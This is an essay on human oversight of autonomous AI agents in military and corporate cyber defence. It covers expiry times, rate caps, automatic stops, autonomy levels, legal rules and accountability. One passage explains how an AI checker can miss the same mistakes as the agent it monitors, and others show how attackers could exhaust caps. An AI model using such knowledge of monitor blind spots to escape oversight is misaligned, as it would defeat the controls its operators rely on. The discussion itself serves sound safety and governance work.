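A sensible first step is to sort actions by reversibility (how quickly and fully staff can undo them) and reach (how many other systems and people they could affect). An action that is hard to undo doesn't always have wide reach. Deleting a file from one laptop may be permanent but affects one person, while a firewall rule that cuts off the whole company takes seconds to remove. Designers can also make an action more reversible before anyone decides who should approve it, for example by having the agent quarantine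 a file instead of deleting it, or suspend an account instead of removing it.

### Expiry times and rate caps

An expiry time ends an action unless someone renews it. Suppose the agent blocks 40 outside addresses an hour and one block in ten is a mistake. Without an expiry time, the company will have 672 mistaken blocks after a week if nobody removes any. If each block expires after 30 minutes, the company will have about two mistaken blocks at any moment.

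An attacker who knows the block lasts half an hour can wait and come back. The agent could renew the block, but without a limit on renewals it could keep the block in place indefinitely. The company might allow two renewals and then require approval.

Letting isolation expire automatically works badly for workstations, because reconnecting a machine after an hour may reconnect the malware on it. When the hour ends, the system should keep the machine offline and send the case to an analyst.

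A rate cap limits how much the agent can do before someone notices a mistake. If a faulty software update makes all 2,000 of a company's workstations look infected, an agent without a cap could isolate them all within minutes. With a cap of five every ten minutes, it would isolate about fifteen by the time an analyst noticed half an hour later.

Malware can spread faster than such a cap allows the agent to isolate machines. If the number of infected machines doubles every minute, one becomes more than a thousand in ten minutes, while the agent is allowed to isolate only five. The system should therefore alert a person who can raise the cap when the agent reaches it. An attacker could also use up the cap by planting signs of infection on five unimportant machines, so that the agent can't isolate the one the attacker is using.

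A cap on the number of machines also counts the login server the same as any other machine. The company could weight each machine by how many services depend on it, but it would need an accurate inventory to do so.

### Automatic stops and tested rollback

An automatic stop suspends the agent's permission when signs suggest it is making mistakes. These should come from outside the agent, for example from calls to the help desk. Suppose staff normally reverse 2 per cent of the agent's isolations, and the company suspends the agent if they reverse three or more in a batch of twenty. While the agent works normally, fewer than one batch in a hundred will trigger the stop by chance. If its error rate jumps to 30 per cent and staff reverse every mistake, about 96 batches in a hundred will trigger it.

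This depends on people noticing the mistakes. Someone whose laptop goes offline will complain at once, but nobody may notice for weeks that the agent has wrongly disabled a monthly backup.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If the agent has disconnected the old login server but not yet started the replacement, nobody can log in. Whoever designs the stop mechanism therefore has to specify what state it should leave the network in.

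Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state. Staff need to test it, because it may depend on the machine the agent has switched off. If an agent disconnects the login server, administrators who log in through that server cannot reconnect it unless the company keeps an emergency account that works without it. Network engineers face a similar risk when they change a distant router, and some routers restore their old settings automatically unless the engineer confirms the new ones within a few minutes. An agent could schedule a reversal in the same way before it disconnects the server. If the disconnection locked the analyst out, the server would reconnect automatically, but this would also restore the intruder's access to it.

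The test should cover the affected machines as well as the command. For example, withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file did not restore the machines that had already crashed.

### Four actions

An army that wanted to apply these ideas might divide decisions as follows.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | How far could effects spread? | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Within seconds, though some messages may be lost | Usually not far, but many services can share one address | The agent, at once, under limits the security team wrote; the block expires |
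| Isolate a workstation | Within minutes if the machine is clean; unsaved work may be lost | Usually one user, but more if the machine controls equipment | The agent, at once, up to a cap; an analyst reviews it soon afterwards |
| Disconnect a logistics server | They can reconnect it quickly, but cannot undo missed deliveries | Warehouses, suppliers and units waiting for fuel or parts | The duty officer, at the time, using a plan that logistics staff helped to write |
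| Act on a foreign network | Often nobody can be sure | Civilian services, other countries and possible retaliation | A commander with legal advice, before the operation; software may act only within the approved plan |

Even the first row needs exceptions, because a cloud company may serve thousands of customers from one address. Blocking that address to stop an attacker could also cut off the payroll provider. The security team can list such addresses in advance and require approval to block them.

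For the logistics server, the plan could distinguish an intruder who is reading delivery orders from one who is changing them. The duty officer might watch an intruder who is only reading for a while, but immediately cut off one who is making changes. She then only has to find out what the intruder is doing, which is a narrower question than whether the army can do without the server tonight.

The plan also has to cover what happens if she does not answer. If the agent may disconnect the server after ten minutes of silence, she is effectively on the loop whenever she is busy. Requiring the agent to wait for her would let an attacker delay the disconnection by keeping her busy. The logistics staff can judge which is worse better than the agent's designers can.

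Where an action takes place matters more than where the attacker is. Using the army's own firewall to block a foreign relay belongs in the first row, while disabling the relay itself belongs in the last, even if the command is just as short.

### Levels of autonomy

Annett and Giordano propose a general scheme called SYNTHComm, short for Synthesized Command and Control. They set out five levels of autonomy and the human involvement each one needs:

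1. Assistive systems gather data and make recommendations. People interpret and check the output before deciding.
2. Advisory systems rank options and predict outcomes. People question the assumptions behind them.
3. Supervisory systems carry out restricted tasks. People watch, with fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews.
4. Conditional systems choose and carry out actions within a defined mission. People exercise authority beforehand, through design and authorisation.
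5. Highly autonomous systems direct themselves across complex environments. People rely on testing before deployment, institutional control and limits in doctrine.

In the four-action example, blocking an address would be at about level four and disconnecting the logistics server at level two. Commanders could adjust the level to the mission and its risk. SYNTHComm also requires a human-in-the-loop checkpoint when an operation crosses a defined escalation threshold, and it keeps decision logs that people can audit.

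Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. A fast attack on the logistics server would be high-risk and leave little time, and they do not say which should take priority. They also leave others to define the escalation thresholds. A checkpoint is itself a form of approval, so it can become a formality like any other approval.

Their broad definition of meaningful human involvement covers the ability to understand, challenge or override a system's output, either when the decision arises or "through upstream design authority". An engineer who set an agent's limits a year earlier could therefore count as involved in tonight's disconnection. That may be reasonable if she understood the network and somebody has kept the limits up to date. Otherwise, involvement can become nominal at the design stage too.

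Mohsin and colleagues also propose five levels for security operations centres, from manual work to full autonomy, and match each to a role for the analyst and a threshold of trust for the task. They object to existing schemes that treat autonomy as fixed, or as either on or off, because tasks differ widely in difficulty and importance. The same assistant might therefore sort phishing emails alone but need approval to disconnect a server. Army Cyber Command's governance board makes a similar task-by-task decision. However, trust has to reflect a measured record on that particular task, and an agent can build up a long record of harmless decisions without ever facing a dangerous one.

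### Putting people where they can judge

Autonomy levels describe how much freedom a machine has, but not which jobs need a person. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers organisations that use AI to write software, defend it and test it for flaws. He rejects a blanket requirement for human oversight and asks what people can supply that another machine cannot.

The final of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge banned human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found, and discovered eighteen previously unknown flaws in real software. Ghanem accepts this as evidence that some systems should run unsupervised. Finding and patching flaws is well suited to unsupervised systems because other software can test the result, but no such test exists for a judgment that an intruder is a spy worth watching.

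He also warns against relying on AI to check AI. The usual defence is to put one safeguard behind another and assume that they fail in different places. If both come from the same model family or learned from similar data, they may fail together. Ghanem uses a formula from research on software reliability:

share of cases in which a mistake gets through = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

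The covariance is positive when the agent and the checker tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose one situation in ten is unusual. The agent proposes something harmful in 1 per cent of ordinary situations and 40 per cent of unusual ones. The checker misses 5 per cent of harmful proposals in ordinary situations and 80 per cent in unusual ones. Averaged across all situations, the agent's error rate is 4.9 per cent and the checker's miss rate is 12.5 per cent. If their failures were unrelated, about 6 harmful actions would get through in every 1,000 situations, but in this example about 32 do.

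Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio, here about five, by testing the checker on the agent's own mistakes and on mistakes planted separately. Fixed rules and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the errors they cover. A person can also provide it, but only if she forms her own view before reading the machine's verdict. Ghanem acknowledges that the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers all share blind spots is still a hypothesis, although researchers have found correlated errors in pairs of models.

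He leaves people three functions: deciding what the system should achieve, answering for it, and halting it as a last resort. In the company's case, staff would decide that wages must go out on the last working day, which no agent could work out reliably from network traffic. The payroll manager can judge that well, but not whether 0.83 is a good score for disconnecting a server.

Halting an agent also takes less knowledge than approving its actions, because a person may see that something is wrong without knowing what the agent should have done. But the person still has to notice the problem, and halting a defensive agent during an attack may be what the attacker wants.

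Ghanem decides how much freedom to give a machine for each action by considering the action's consequences, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify the result, and how exposed it is to an adversary. The last two are useful additions to reversibility and reach. For example, isolating a workstation is easy to reverse and affects few people, but an attacker can fake the evidence for doing it. A company might therefore let the agent isolate one machine without approval but become suspicious if it tries to isolate twenty.

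### When the company is wrong about its own network

All of these schemes require someone to classify actions in advance, and a rule can depend on a wrong classification for months. Suppose a company has 200 servers. Ten are hubs, but the inventory wrongly lists two of them as minor, and the agent may disconnect any server on the minor list without approval. If it disconnects 50 different servers from that list in a year, picked at random, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one is a hub. The real chance would probably be higher, because intruders prefer machines that lead to many others.

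Such errors are common enough to plan for. Mohsin and colleagues report that it is hard for security tools to keep inventories current in complex networks. They add that logs are sometimes missing or inaccurate, and single out those from domain controllers, the servers that check logins on many company networks. Missing logs from these servers can hide an intruder's movements. So when the company needs to classify a server like the one in the example, it may know the least about it.

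Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Isolating one of the dispatch office's ten workstations may be fine, but isolating all ten would stop the company from shipping goods. A cap on unapproved isolations in each department would catch this, if someone had thought to group the machines that way. The agent should not classify its own actions, since an agent that misunderstands an action will probably mislabel it too.

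Some limits depend less on an accurate forecast. If the agent may disconnect the login server for only five minutes before the server reconnects automatically, nine unknown services will lose new logins for five minutes rather than all night. The short disconnection won't expel the intruder, but it may give the analyst time to disable the intruder's accounts. Rate caps help in the same way when harm builds up over many actions.

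Expiry times and caps on further actions do not help with an action that does all its damage at once. They cannot undo the harm once an agent has wiped a disk that has no backup or released a program that copies itself. For such actions, people need a good forecast of the effects beforehand or a rule against the action.

The company could also treat every server as having wide reach until staff have checked what depends on it. This is safer than assuming that an unlisted connection does not exist. But if staff have checked only half the servers, the agent must ask before acting on the other half, and the analyst's queue, which the limits were meant to shorten, grows again. The best way to prevent this is for staff to check dependencies during quiet months, starting with the servers the agent asks about most often.

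### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

The law of armed conflict also restricts what commanders may authorise in advance, but it applies only during an armed conflict, and its most detailed targeting rules apply only to attacks. Pouw and Pijpers, writing for the Lieber Institute, assume that most offensive cyber operations take place in peacetime, under human rights law and other rules.

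Article 49(1) of the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". An operation meets the definition if its planners can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. States disagree about whether stopping a computer from working counts as damage and whether data is an object. Of the four actions in the table, only the one on a foreign network could normally be an attack, since the others affect the defender's own systems.

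If a cyber operation is an attack, the rule of distinction requires the attackers to aim at military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. A server can serve both an army and a hospital, and its use can change without any outward sign. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing methods that reduce civilian harm. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

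These duties affect how a commander can write limits, though they don't require a person to approve every step an agent takes. Permission to attack "the enemy's relay servers" would leave the agent to verify each target, so a list of servers that staff have checked would be safer. The duty to suspend an attack is a reason to include automatic stops and keep watching for civilian effects. Expiry dates matter too, because the military advantage that justified some civilian harm in March may be gone by May.

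Pouw and Pijpers observe that people generally stay involved in planning, but their oversight weakens during target selection, execution and monitoring. The Protocol requires the people who plan and decide on attacks to take precautions, so a commander could argue that she made her decision when she approved the agent's limits. That argument is weaker if the agent later picks targets she never considered. States must also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36, but an AI system that adapts may behave differently after its review.

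Pouw and Pijpers illustrate the uncertainty over what counts as an attack with two allied states that use the same autonomous malware. The malware disables the enemy's military systems and spreads to civilian ones, with severe consequences for the population. One state considers this an attack and applies the targeting rules, while the other considers it an ordinary military operation and does not, although both owe civilians constant care. Pouw and Pijpers fear that states will design AI operations to stay just below the threshold of an attack. In such cases, an agent's software may limit it more strictly than any law its owner accepts, or may not limit it at all.

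The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though it accepts that the law of war binds its forces.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known American policy on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from its scope. The first edition, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also excluded them. The directive is therefore not a general rule that a person must approve what military AI does, though it is easily mistaken for one.

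When the revised directive took effect, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that it excluded cyber systems because a number of other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). An AI agent on a military network therefore doesn't need approval under this directive, though it may under other rules, such as those for operations in foreign networks.

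Even for the weapons it covers, the directive does not require a human in the loop. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The directive allows such weapons, but senior officials must usually approve them before formal development and again before deployment.

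Some defensive weapons are exempt from that senior review. They include systems that protect a base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles and an operator supervises them. In these cases the department accepted a human on the loop, for much the same reason that supporters give for delegation in cyber defence.

The policy may be about to change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The paragraph ordering the update mentions the chain of command and operational authorities, but not cyberspace. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the policy in force. A new edition could remove the exclusion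 for cyber operations or change the wording on human judgment, so it is worth checking the date of the text before relying on either.

The directive is still a useful model for cyber limits. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request operator input. It needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms or commanders want to use it in a substantially different environment. A cyber command could copy most of this, but it would have to replace the geographic area with a list of machines, since two servers in the same room may be unrelated.

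### Who is responsible for a limit that fails

Suppose the army's agent, acting within its limits, disconnects the logistics server and a unit runs out of fuel. Nobody approved that disconnection. The engineers built the agent, a staff officer wrote the limit, a commander authorised it, and the duty officer was watching another screen.

Annett and Giordano warn that responsibility can be spread so thinly across a system's life that nobody clearly holds it. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 offers one way to divide it, although it does not cover cyber operations. It requires the organisations that develop a weapon to test it realistically and certify that operators are properly trained. Commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. By analogy, if the agent failed on the kind of network for which engineers had tested it, the developers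 would be the first to answer for the failure, but if the commander had moved it to an untested network, she would be.

In the United States, NSPM-11 places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes, and a person must approve AI changes to functions critical for security or safety. These reviewers usually have more time than an analyst facing an intruder, but they too can face long queues if AI writes most of the code.

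Moving blame to designers can be unfair. An engineer who could not have known about the payroll run did not choose to interrupt it, and punishing her would not teach the next engineer much. Her organisation may still owe an explanation, and it can repair the damage and correct the limit. Blaming individuals is easier to justify when they ignored a risk they had found or skipped a test they knew was needed.

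Evidence also suggests that design-stage oversight can become a formality. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

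Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The uses KJZZ mentions include identifying targets and processing surveillance, but not defending networks. Still, an organisation that does not monitor a system after deployment will struggle to notice when a limit is out of date.

Investigating harm afterwards also requires staff. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found serious gaps in the department's programme for reducing civilian harm, including lost staff, a data system that was no longer funded and a senior committee that had stopped meeting. At the same hearing in September, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged lawmakers to ask whether people can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards.

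To review a cyber agent's conduct, an auditor would need a list of its actions, the version of the limit in force at the time, the name of the commander who approved that limit, and the inventory the commander relied on. With these, the auditor could tell whether the agent broke the limit, the commander approved a bad one, or someone knowingly left services off the inventory.
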